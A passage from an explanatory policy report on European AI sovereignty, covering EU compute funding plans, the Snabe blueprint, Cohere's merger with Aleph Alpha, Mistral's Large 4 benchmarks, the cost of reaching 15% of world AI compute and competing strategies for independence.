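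| €9.3 million, CADA | Running costs over seven years | All of it |
| €500 billion | Ursula von der Leyen's estimate of what Europe needs | None; it is an estimate |

These figures can't be added together. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, and the companies behind the €150 billion pledge would have made some of those investments anyway.

A gigafactory is a data centre large enough to train advanced models. When the Commission launched InvestAI, it described a site with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, half as many as xAI's Colossus cluster has. Seven sites of that size would hold 700,000 chips, equal to about 4% of the world's current AI compute if each chip were only as powerful as an Nvidia H100. Newer chips are considerably more powerful, but the rest of the world is also buying them.

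The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its share. Private investors pay the rest. Split across seven sites, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion each, close to the Commission's early estimate of the full cost of one. This suggests that the €30 billion includes the private money. If all of it qualified for EU funding, the EU would pay up to €5.1 billion. If national governments paid the same, private investors would pay the remaining €19.8 billion.

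Those investors will want to know who will use the machines. An American cloud company can fill a new data centre with its own products and existing customers, while a gigafactory consortium has to find most of its users. If too few European developers need that much computing power, the consortium might rent it to American ones. That would earn money and keep the machines in Europe, but do little to reduce dependence on American models.

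A proposal from November 2026 would create a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy shares in companies. A company wouldn't have to repay the money but would give up part of its ownership. This would help make up for Europe's shortage of venture capital, and public shareholders might also be able to resist a foreign takeover like Google's purchase of DeepMind. The risk is that officials might keep supporting a weak company because the public owns part of it.

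### The Snabe blueprint

On 30 November 2026, Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, set out a strategy of ten initiatives. His main target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, up from under 5% now.

This is far more ambitious than CADA's target. Suppose the world's AI capacity, now about 30 gigawatts, triples by 2030. If Europe also tripled its capacity, its share would stay the same. To reach 15% it would need about 13 gigawatts, roughly 7 to 13 times the 1 to 2 gigawatts it has today. (Whether Europe can afford that is a separate dispute.)

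Snabe would prioritise industrial AI over frontier models. Industrial AI means systems for particular jobs, such as controlling a production line, designing a part or spotting a fault in a turbine. European manufacturers have decades of data from this work, which American laboratories can't collect from the internet. A specialised model also costs much less to train than a frontier model, so a European company could cover its fixed costs with fewer customers.

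This strategy's weakness is that developers often build specialised systems on top of a general model. If that model is American and closed, a German factory's AI could stop working for the same reason as the Lyon hospital's summaries. Open-weight models would avoid this problem, but someone has to keep producing good ones. The Commission's proposal covers both frontier and industrial AI, with separate grand challenges for each.

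Snabe's report is advice, so neither the Commission nor any government has to follow it. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, is also investigating possible conflicts of interest. Snabe has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens since 2018, and Siemens sells AI to factories, so it could benefit from a strategy that favours industrial AI. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the case for industrial AI doesn't depend on who makes it, but the Commission will find it harder to use his report to justify spending while the investigation continues.

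### What has legal force

Very little of this programme has legal force yet:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CADA | Proposed law; needs the approval of Parliament and the Council |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed law; needs the approval of Parliament and the Council |
| Open Source Strategy | Commission policy; needs no vote and creates no duties |
| AI gigafactories | Call issued in July 2026 under rules the Council had already adopted |
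| InvestAI | Investment target, not a law |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Snabe blueprint | Advice to the Commission; no vote planned |

The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. If CADA takes as long, it will enter into force around January 2028 and apply a year later. Governments would finish their first risk assessments by January 2029, and a ministry that had to change supplier could take until early 2030. The Commission aims for the most critical public uses to run on sovereign services by 2035.

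### Objections from three directions

American cloud companies have the most to lose. They have spent heavily on separate European clouds with European staff, and they argue that a company's nationality has little to do with how secure its service is. They are right that a badly run European cloud can be easier to hack than a well-run American one. But the Commission is also worried about lawful orders from a foreign government, which good security doesn't protect customers from.

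The companies may have a stronger argument in trade law. The EU has promised foreign bidders access to many public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement, which allows exceptions that are necessary to protect public order. An exception for police files is easy to defend, but it would be much harder to defend one for every public activity in the sectors that CADA covers, which include postal services, waste collection and food. The Commission has reduced this legal risk by leaving level 2 open to foreign companies.

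Smaller member states have fought over this before. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, pointed out that a 2023 draft of an EU security certificate for cloud services would have reserved its top grade for companies headquartered in the EU. Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the governments that resisted, and the EU still hasn't adopted the certificate. CADA needs a certificate too, so until one exists, companies would have to use national schemes.

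The same governments have similar reasons to be wary of CADA. Many small countries have no large cloud company, so much of their level 3 and 4 spending would probably go to French or German suppliers. They would also pay to move their systems. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), let the proposal go ahead but asked for migration costs to be included in its summary of costs and benefits. The Commission's main offers to smaller countries are joint purchasing and a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could rent each other's spare capacity. Membership would cost about €75,000 a year at first, falling to around €30,000 as more joined.

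Advocates of stricter rules, including many European cloud companies, think CADA leaves too much of the market to American suppliers. Most public services would need only level 1, for which American companies assess themselves. At level 2, the Commission seems to contradict its own reasoning. It argues that "sovereign" versions of foreign clouds don't solve the problem of foreign laws, but it would let a foreign-owned company qualify if it takes the "necessary legal, technical and organisational measures". The CLOUD Act would still apply to American-owned companies that took such measures, so protection at this level will depend on what auditors accept as preventing access.

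Audited companies would choose and pay their own auditors. A national authority would then review the result, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European base. For several of the largest American companies, that is Ireland or Luxembourg, whose economies benefit from hosting them. The Commission has tried to address this by giving other countries' authorities 60 days to object and making its own decision binding if they can't agree.

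Eurosmart (2026), which represents digital security companies, wants regular reviews of the criteria and better reporting on how public bodies use the levels. The Commission has already proposed a review at least every 18 months, so the request for better reporting would add more than the request for reviews. Without reliable figures, nobody could tell how often ministries claim an exception for disproportionate cost.

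## What are other G7 countries and their AI companies building?

The governments of France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and Japan are paying for computing power and backing domestic AI developers, while continuing to buy American AI. The strongest of these developers is Mistral, in Paris. Its newest model, Large 4, is the best open-weight model from outside China, but in late 2026 it scored 26 on an index where the leading American model scored 65. Mistral and its counterparts still depend on American chips and, to a lesser degree, on American investors and cloud companies.

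### Buying American AI on local terms

When President Trump visited Britain in September 2025, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion there, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. The British government's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports domestic AI companies and research, had up to £500 million, about a sixtieth of the total American pledge. The government also signed voluntary cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website.

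The two governments signed a technology agreement during the same visit. Britain had hoped for a special position in American technology policy, but three months later Washington suspended the agreement, using it as leverage in disputes over British food standards and digital taxes. The companies' investments did not formally depend on the agreement.

Germany and Japan have tried similar arrangements on a smaller scale. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for German public bodies. It would run OpenAI's models in German data centres, through an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology. The next month, Japan's Digital Agency and OpenAI agreed to bring OpenAI's models to civil servants.

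Local conditions like these mainly protect data. They would not have kept Anthropic's two newest models available in June 2026.

### Paying for alternatives

Each of the six governments also has a programme to build up domestic technology:

| Country | Main instrument | Sum | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Data-centre investment that Macron announced in February 2025 | €109 billion, nearly all private pledges | Sites in development, including a campus near Paris due to open from 2028 |
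| Germany | National AI strategy | €5 billion since 2018 | Public research computing and state contracts with Aleph Alpha |
| Italy | State-backed venture capital, under a law of September 2025 | Up to €1 billion | Domyn, a Milan company that sells models to banks and other regulated businesses |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol from an earlier programme |
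| Canada | Compute strategy of 2024, and shares in Cohere | C$2 billion, plus up to C$1.6 billion | Cohere's models |
| Japan | Subsidised computing for developers, and a planned national model company | About ¥1 trillion over five years, reported in December 2025 | Models much smaller than Large 4 |

These sums measure different things. France's total includes €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, which means foreign investors will own much of the new capacity in France. The German figure covers eight years of research and other spending, and comes from a Cohere blog post summarised in Digital Magazin's *Cohere* (2026). According to the same post, Canada has committed more than C$5 billion to AI since 2017.

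Much of what governments have built is public supercomputers. Germany's Jupiter, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. They are useful to universities and small companies, but hundreds of research projects share them, while xAI could use most of its much larger Colossus cluster for one model.

Japan has come closest to paying for models directly. Since 2024, its economy ministry has paid part of selected developers' computing costs. One of them, Tokyo's Preferred Networks, trained a model with 100 billion parameters (weights), about a tenth as many as Mistral's Large 4. A new company planned in December 2025 would involve Preferred Networks and SoftBank and aim to build a model with around a trillion. Mistral reached that size in October 2026, so a Japanese model that takes several years to build would probably be well behind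 the frontier when released.

### Canada buys a share of Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, builds models for businesses and governments that want to control where their data goes. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out the terms on which Ottawa will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It must also remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada. The government will pay in stages and check the company's progress, so Ottawa's influence should be strongest before the last payment.

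Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment in Cohere gives Canadians "a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. The government has not said what percentage it will own, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. If it invests the full C$1.6 billion at the C$35.7 billion valuation Cohere is aiming for, it will own about 4.5%. Unless its shares carry special rights, that is too little to block a sale or a change of strategy, so its influence will depend more on the conditions of the investment than on its votes.

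Cohere aims to raise C$7 billion in a funding round led by Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl (Cohere (2026)). Only the first part had closed when Cohere announced the round on 29 October, but the company had secured most of the money by mid-November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). In 2024, the Canadian government offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Cohere arranged to use that capacity in a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

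In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney urged "middle powers", countries with less weight than the United States or China, to act together. Cohere is his main example in AI. He announced the investment while hosting EU leaders in Montreal, and presented Cohere's merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha as something Canada and Europe had built together. Sean Mullin, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto, told CTV News that Cohere won't replace the American giants but that Canada and Europe need an alternative. That is a more realistic aim than Cohere's own goal of building models that compete with the best in the world.

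### Aleph Alpha gives up the race

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's answer to OpenAI. It announced more than $500 million in funding in late 2023, but part of that was research and business commitments instead of cash, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In September 2024, it stopped competing to build ever larger models and turned to software that lets customers run other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said at the time that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. He lost his post as chief executive a year later.

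In April 2026, Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, valuing the combined company at about $20 billion. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive one Cohere share for every nine of their own. The merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg, and will run its models on STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud service, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*. The merger was in its final stages in mid-November.

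Germany therefore no longer has a large general-purpose model developer of its own, although it has an important share in a Canadian one. Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects the two sides to share power in practice because Cohere brings most of the engineering and the German side brings capital and political backing (ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*). This is probably better for the German government than continuing alone, because the developer can spread its training costs over customers in two countries, and a Canadian partner is less likely than an American one to have to cut off German ministries.

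### Mistral's money and machines

Mistral is the main European company still training large general-purpose models. In September 2026, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round by a European technology company. Samsung led the round alongside the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose anchor investor is the European Commission. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, and the state of Luxembourg also invested. A year earlier, the Dutch company ASML had bought 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

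Even with its European record, Mistral has raised far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд* reports that in June the data company PitchBook put the total raised at about $4 billion for Mistral, $161 billion for Anthropic and $186 billion for OpenAI. The September round would bring Mistral's total to about $7.5 billion, about 4% of OpenAI's June figure.

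Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Annual recurring revenue is usually the latest month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, so the company's actual revenue for the year will be lower.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to one in Borlänge, Sweden, which it plans to open in 2027. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, told the Financial Times that the new funding would give the company an "amount of compute that is very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

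He also told CNBC that the compute Mistral owns would grow by "around 100% in the next five years". If he meant it would double, Mistral would fall far behind laboratories that have increased their training compute about fourfold every year. But he had just said that Mistral wanted to rely entirely on its own capacity, so he may have meant the share it owns would approach 100%.

Some of that capacity will go to Microsoft, which signed a deal worth billions for Mistral's European data-centre capacity in July 2026, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*. The deal gives Mistral steady income to pay for its data centres, much as cloud customers help pay for Amazon's. It also uses up computing power that European developers might otherwise have rented.

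### How good is Large 4?

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October and published its weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 5% of them for each piece of text, because it sends each piece to a few specialised parts of the network. That makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

The research company Artificial Analysis combines several hard tests into its Intelligence Index. On the version in use in early October, the Large 4 preview scored 38 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Artificial Analysis (2026) then introduced a harder version, on which 60% of the score depends on tests with private questions or answers. The results on the new scale are:

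| Model | Developer | Public weights? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | No | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Not yet in late October | 46 |
| Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |

The Fable score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and dates from November. The Large 4 score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, which gives the earlier preview a score of 25. The new tests separate Mistral's model more clearly from the leaders, though the model itself did not get worse. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models also grew, from 3 points to 12. One possible reason is that developers cannot train on private questions, which gives the new version an advantage as a measure of general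 ability.

Between the preview and the release, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of completing tasks by typing computer commands, from 28% to 41%. That test makes up a tenth of the index, so the improvement added about 1.3 points, enough to account for the model's whole rise from 25 to 26. The extra training mostly helped programmers.

Mistral describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. It reports that the model scored 19.7% on one private coding test, just ahead of China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. On another index of coding agents, Large 4 is one point behind China's GLM-5.3. Open models are close enough that the claim is fair, but the lead is tiny. Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), titled after Mistral's nickname for the model, that Large 4 is "mid-pack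 overall".

### What the gap means for users

Index makers choose tests that the best models still fail, and most office tasks are easier, so a score of 26 against 65 does not mean that Large 4 does 40% as much work. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka breaks the 26 down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The model's weakest area, science, matters far more to a drug company than to a town hall.

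Large 4 may well be good enough for the hospital in Lyon. No test in the index covers French medical notes, so the hospital would have to try both models on its own records and have doctors compare the results. In Mistral's blind coding comparison, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for 78% of the prompts and Large 4 for 22%, which suggests the doctors might also prefer the weaker model's answer in some cases.

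The gap matters more when an AI agent works through a long task alone, because mistakes accumulate. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the difference is hard to notice in a single step. But over 20 steps, if one mistake ruins the task, the first model succeeds about 82% of the time and the second about 36%. A company that wants an agent to rewrite a large piece of software would therefore lose much more by choosing the weaker model than the hospital would.

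Mistral has aimed Large 4 at cybersecurity in particular. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI models. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Lautier), Orange Cyberdefense now works with the model, as does ENISA, the EU agency that lost access to Mythos in June. Large 4 scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' index of finding and fixing software flaws, behind two Chinese open models that scored 56% and 57%.

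Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that asks models to reproduce and repair a real flaw. Maier points out that several leading American models scored near zero because they refused to try. The result shows that Large 4 is available for this work, but it is little evidence of how its skill compares with that of other models. Availability may matter most to a defender whose American model refuses the job.

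Lautier reports that a compressed version of the model needs four Nvidia data-centre processors. Running it privately would probably cost a hospital a few hundred thousand dollars for these and the rest of the server. The hospital could instead pay Mistral $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, but it would then depend on a supplier's servers again. The licence allows users to run and modify the weights for free, but any company that sells access to the model as a service, such as a French cloud company offering Large 4 to hospitals, needs Mistral's permission.

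### Sakana AI's cheaper route

Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo in 2023 by two former Google researchers and a former Japanese diplomat, avoids competing on model size. In its early research, a program modelled on evolution combined parts of existing open models, tested the results, kept the best and repeated the process. This costs far less than training from scratch, and it produced models that handle Japanese better than the originals. But the company relies on other developers' open models, many of which are now Chinese.

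In November 2025, Sakana raised about ¥20 billion at a valuation of roughly $2.6 billion, a small fraction of Mistral's. Its main known customers are Japanese financial companies, including the bank MUFG, which is also an investor. Sakana is a useful source of AI expertise for Japan, but it does not replace a frontier laboratory or aim to.

### Who buys from them

Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, BMW, ASML and HSBC. Its most significant public contract is with the French armed forces ministry, which announced in January 2026 that all its services could use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. In November 2025, the French and German governments agreed with Mistral and SAP to develop AI tools for public administration, and planned to sign a binding contract by mid-2026.

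Cohere reports 300 customers, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, and the German submarine maker TKMS. It also says its customer base grew twentyfold in a year, which implies it had about 15 customers a year earlier. That seems very few for a company founded in 2019, so it may be counting only a certain kind of contract. TKMS was one of two finalists to build Canada's new submarines, which may partly explain its interest in a Canadian AI supplier. The Canadian government signed an agreement with Cohere in 2025 to look for uses for its AI in the public service, but this is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase.

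Aleph Alpha brings the merged company contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state government of Baden-Württemberg. The German government has promised to be an anchor customer and to give sovereign AI priority in public purchasing. A reliable state customer could help a developer as much as a subsidy, because it also gives private customers a reason to trust the product. Officials may end up with a weaker tool because they chose it for its origin, but they can limit that risk by testing it against an American one before they buy.

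### The American parts inside

All of these companies rely on American technology or money. Mistral's chips come from Nvidia, which also owns shares in Mistral and Cohere and has invested in Sakana. Part of the C$1.7 billion that Cohere has to spend on computing in Canada will probably go back to Nvidia as payment for chips. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, along with funds managed by BlackRock, joined Mistral's latest funding round. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA helped create, has a stake in Sakana.

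Mistral's American minority shareholders cannot switch off its models. Their influence would matter most if an American company tried to buy Mistral, because they might support the sale for the profit. The French government can block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, so it could still intervene.

Chips are a bigger weakness. Mistral's existing processors would keep running under an export ban, but its Swedish data centre is meant to use Vera Rubin, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Without them, Mistral could not train the "bigger and faster models" that Mensch has promised. He argues that Mistral must keep training its own models because customers want a guarantee of better ones in a year's time. Mistral's ability to meet that guarantee depends on Nvidia's deliveries, and therefore on US export policy.

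Microsoft's Foundry was the first outside cloud service to offer Mistral Large 4. A European company that uses the model there could lose access if the US government ordered Microsoft to cut it off, though it could then run the public weights elsewhere. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, also meets some of its customers' demand with a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it offers on its own platform.

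Mistral's growth could tie it more closely to the United States. Mensch wants to expand there, and a substantial American business would make Mistral more likely to fall under the jurisdiction of American courts. A CLOUD Act warrant could then require Mistral to hand over data it holds in France. The risk is smaller for the French armed forces than for ordinary customers of Mistral's online service, because the armed forces run the models on infrastructure that France controls.

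## How much independence is worth paying for?

A backup model that can take over if an American one becomes unavailable would cost a European hospital or ministry fairly little. Hosting 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, as several European strategies propose, would cost roughly €1.5 trillion to €1.8 trillion. The debate is over which dependencies are dangerous and how much money or quality Europeans should give up to reduce them, since hardly anyone in it wants full self-sufficiency.

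### Make Europe costly to cut off

The best-known case for heavy spending is a fictional five-year scenario that a group of European AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published on 11 June 2026, the day before the order to Anthropic. In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), Washington rations frontier AI by country in 2029, and American cloud companies halve the computing power that most of Europe can rent. By 2031 the White House is demanding control of ASML, and Europe has nothing left to bargain with.

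The group assumes that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but within years, and that a continent with plenty of compute is harder to bully. It wants tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, partly built with American companies, on terms that guarantee access to frontier models. It also wants a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The group thinks that Europe probably can't compete in large language models any more and that "leverage comes from being indispensable", though critics often read its plan as a call to build a European rival to OpenAI.

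The Transformative AI Strategy of September 2026 has a similar aim and more prominent backers, including the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want Europe's share of compute to rise from 5% to 15% by 2030 and want a group of willing governments to use ASML's position as leverage.

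The June order is good evidence for the group's premise, since European governments could do little except ask for access. The scenario's later events are much less certain because each depends on the ones before it. The group doesn't present the scenario as a prediction, according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026).

The remedy also has a weakness, because American companies would own many of the new data centres and American law would still apply to them. Hosting the centres could help if the companies came to rely on European sites to serve customers elsewhere, since a break with Europe would then hurt the companies too. But that may not deter Washington, which in June accepted the damage to Anthropic's business at home.

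### What 15% of the world's compute would cost

Snabe's blueprint puts the 15% target at 36 gigawatts by 2030, according to Al Bayan and HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause*. That implies a world total of 240 gigawatts.

In August 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50–60 billion (€43–52 billion at $1.16 to the euro), about $35 billion of it for Nvidia's equipment. Europe has at most 2 gigawatts today, so it would need about 34 more, at a cost of €1.5–1.8 trillion. Because Huang sells most of the equipment, it is useful to check his figure against a cheaper example. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $7 billion for 300 megawatts, or €20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 34 gigawatts would still cost almost €700 billion, excluding buildings and power supply.

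The sums that European leaders cite would buy much less:

| Headline sum | What it is meant to pay for | Capacity it would buy | Share of the 34 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | At least seven AI gigafactories | 0.6–0.7 gigawatts | 2% |
| €200 billion | All AI investment under InvestAI | 3.9–4.6 gigawatts | 11–14% |
| €500 billion | Chip factories, computing power and advanced models | 10–12 gigawatts | 28–34% |

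Only €10 billion of the €30 billion would be public money, according to the European Commission's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November targeting over €30 billion* (2026). Von der Leyen expects the €500 billion to come from private investors and the next EU budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The €500 billion also has to cover chip factories and models, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), so the table overstates what it would buy in data centres.

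According to The National's *'Making our own choices': EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026), the Commission estimates that Europe needs €200 billion by 2036 to expand data centres of every kind, and wants 65 gigawatts within a decade, up from 12 in 2025. This €200 billion is not the same as InvestAI's. It works out at less than €4 billion per gigawatt, under a tenth of Huang's price, so it probably leaves out most of the chips.

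The size of the bill depends heavily on how fast the rest of the world builds. McKinsey expects about 220 gigawatts of demand for all data centres by 2030, with AI accounting for about 70%, according to slides by Schaubroeck (2026), in *Sovereign AI*. Europe 2031 forecasts around 370 gigawatts for AI alone by 2031. At Huang's price, the same 15% could cost anything from €500 billion to nearly €3 trillion:

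| Forecast of world AI capacity | 15% of it | Cost of reaching it from 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 gigawatts in 2030, if today's total triples | 13.5 gigawatts | €0.5–0.6 trillion |
| 154 gigawatts in 2030, from McKinsey's figures | 23 gigawatts | €0.9–1.1 trillion |
| 240 gigawatts in 2030, implied by the Snabe blueprint | 36 gigawatts | €1.5–1.8 trillion |
| 370 gigawatts in 2031, Europe 2031 | 55 gigawatts | €2.3–2.8 trillion |

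Much of the cost also recurs. AI World, a site that tracks data centres, expects most of the AI compute of 2026 to be outdated for training large models by 2031. If Europe replaced the chips in 36 gigawatts of data centres every five years at today's prices, it would spend about €220 billion a year, more than InvestAI's entire target. The actual cost would be lower because older chips can still run models for users.

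Customers would pay for much of this investment, though. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026) calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 in Europe in 2025 and earns about $8,540 when it powers the newest AI chips at Amazon's list prices. A gigawatt of data centre capacity rented out all year at that rate would bring in $75 billion, more than it cost to build. Big customers pay far less than list price and no data centre is always full, but the margin explains why private companies are building so many. The think tank doesn't expect Europe to match American spending. It proposes a public European price for compute, so that banks can estimate what a data centre will earn and lend against it.

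Activists writing in Tech Policy Press expect American companies to dominate the new sites (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*). Europe could reach 15% with little public money if American companies built most of the capacity. If Europe owned the capacity, it would pay far more.

Money may not be the main constraint. Europe 2031 assumes that chipmakers are already producing almost as many AI chips as they can, so extra chips for Europe would have to come from other regions, mostly the United States. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three suppliers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm (The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*). All three are American, so Washington could refuse the export licences.

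Electricity is another limit. S&P Global's *European data center power demand to double by 2030, straining grids* (2025) forecasts that Europe's data centres will need 36 gigawatts in total in 2030, as much as the AI target alone. Thorne and colleagues report that data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity last year and added an average of €360 to household bills between 2015 and 2023, while directly employing 3,300 people. They want a pause on large new sites until the Commission shows why Europe needs to triple its capacity. They also argue that many existing data centres have room to spare. That is a reason to doubt the general target, but room in an ordinary data centre doesn't provide AI chips.

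### Control some layers and accept dependence in others

In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues for selective sovereignty. She considers complete technological sovereignty an illusion and "vassalisation" unacceptable. Her premise is that dependence is dangerous in some layers of the AI stack and tolerable in others.

A government can choose between the layers by asking how quickly a cut-off would hurt and how long a replacement would take. By this test, a spare model and a European company able to run it rank well ahead of a European chip factory, because access to a model can be cut off within hours while existing chips keep working. The factory would also cost far more.

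The approach is attractive because it makes a small budget go further. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* describes Snabe's plan in similar terms, as building enough European capacity to keep a choice of supplier without trying to build every part of the supply chain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* also treats sovereignty as leverage rather than self-sufficiency, although it calls for Europe to match other powers' investment.

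Politicians find it hard to be selective, however, because every industry can argue that its layer is essential. The Snabe blueprint, for example, leaves little out. Besides AI for six sectors of the economy, it calls for European models, computing capacity, a chip design centre and factories for the most advanced chips. To save time and money, it suggests that Europe license a market leader's manufacturing process or attract a foreign chipmaker instead of developing its own process.

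### Use AI well and specialise

Soumaya Keynes argues that Europe can gain from AI without making the best models. She mocks the idea that it could catch up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years on a frontier model, comparing it to her own dream, as a slow weekend runner, of becoming an Olympic sprinter.

Snabe agrees about the models but not about the computing power. He told the Financial Times that Europe shouldn't compete at any price with American and Chinese frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*.

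*How Europe can compete with the US and China on AI*, a TechRadar article by two Accenture executives, reports that about 90% of the more than 9,000 tasks their company analysed didn't need a frontier model. It also describes a one-billion-parameter model at the European Patent Office that processes 400,000 pages a day with an error rate below 1%. Accenture sells this kind of advice, and the article doesn't explain how Accenture's analysts decided what a task needed. The patent office example is more persuasive because the work is real and it's easy to see why a small model is enough.

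Even if the 90% figure is right, it is a share of tasks and doesn't reflect their value. If each task in the other 10% were worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, then out of every 100 tasks, the ten difficult ones would be worth 100 units and the 90 easy ones 90, so over half the value would need a frontier model. Finding a dangerous flaw in a bank's software or designing a new drug could easily be worth ten times as much as rewriting an email.

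Europe also has a lot to gain from wider use of AI. Von der Leyen says an average of 37% of EU companies used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland, according to Report.az. Finnish companies buy the same American models as everyone else, so better access to frontier models can't explain the gap. But if companies elsewhere caught up with Finland using closed American models, the next cut-off would do more damage.

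### Leave the race

*Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, by the writer and business adviser Jo Caudron, is a direct reply to Europe 2031. Caudron thinks Europe can't win the race for the most powerful model, and that winning it wouldn't benefit most Europeans. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari, which is useless to someone trying to improve public transport in Paris. He considers last year's model, which impressed people at the time, good enough for most work. He wants Europe to pursue the best economic and social use of AI instead, which he calls a marathon.

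Caudron's best argument is that trying to close the compute gap would make Europe more dependent, because it would have to fill new data centres with Nvidia chips and American models. He considers guaranteed access a contradiction in terms, since American law would still apply to the American companies supplying it. Judging by the events of June, he is right that Washington could break any guarantee Europe obtained.

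He is less convincing on the danger of staying out. He argues that no superpower can use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an all-out attack, but governments can also use AI to apply pressure in smaller ways. Washington, for example, withdrew two models from every foreign customer for 18 days without causing such a collapse.

Caudron's marathon would also take a great deal of computing power. If every European hospital, factory and school used AI every day, Europe would need data centres to run the models, even if it never trained one at the frontier. His argument is therefore stronger against joining the race to train frontier models than against building data centres.

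### Control the companies

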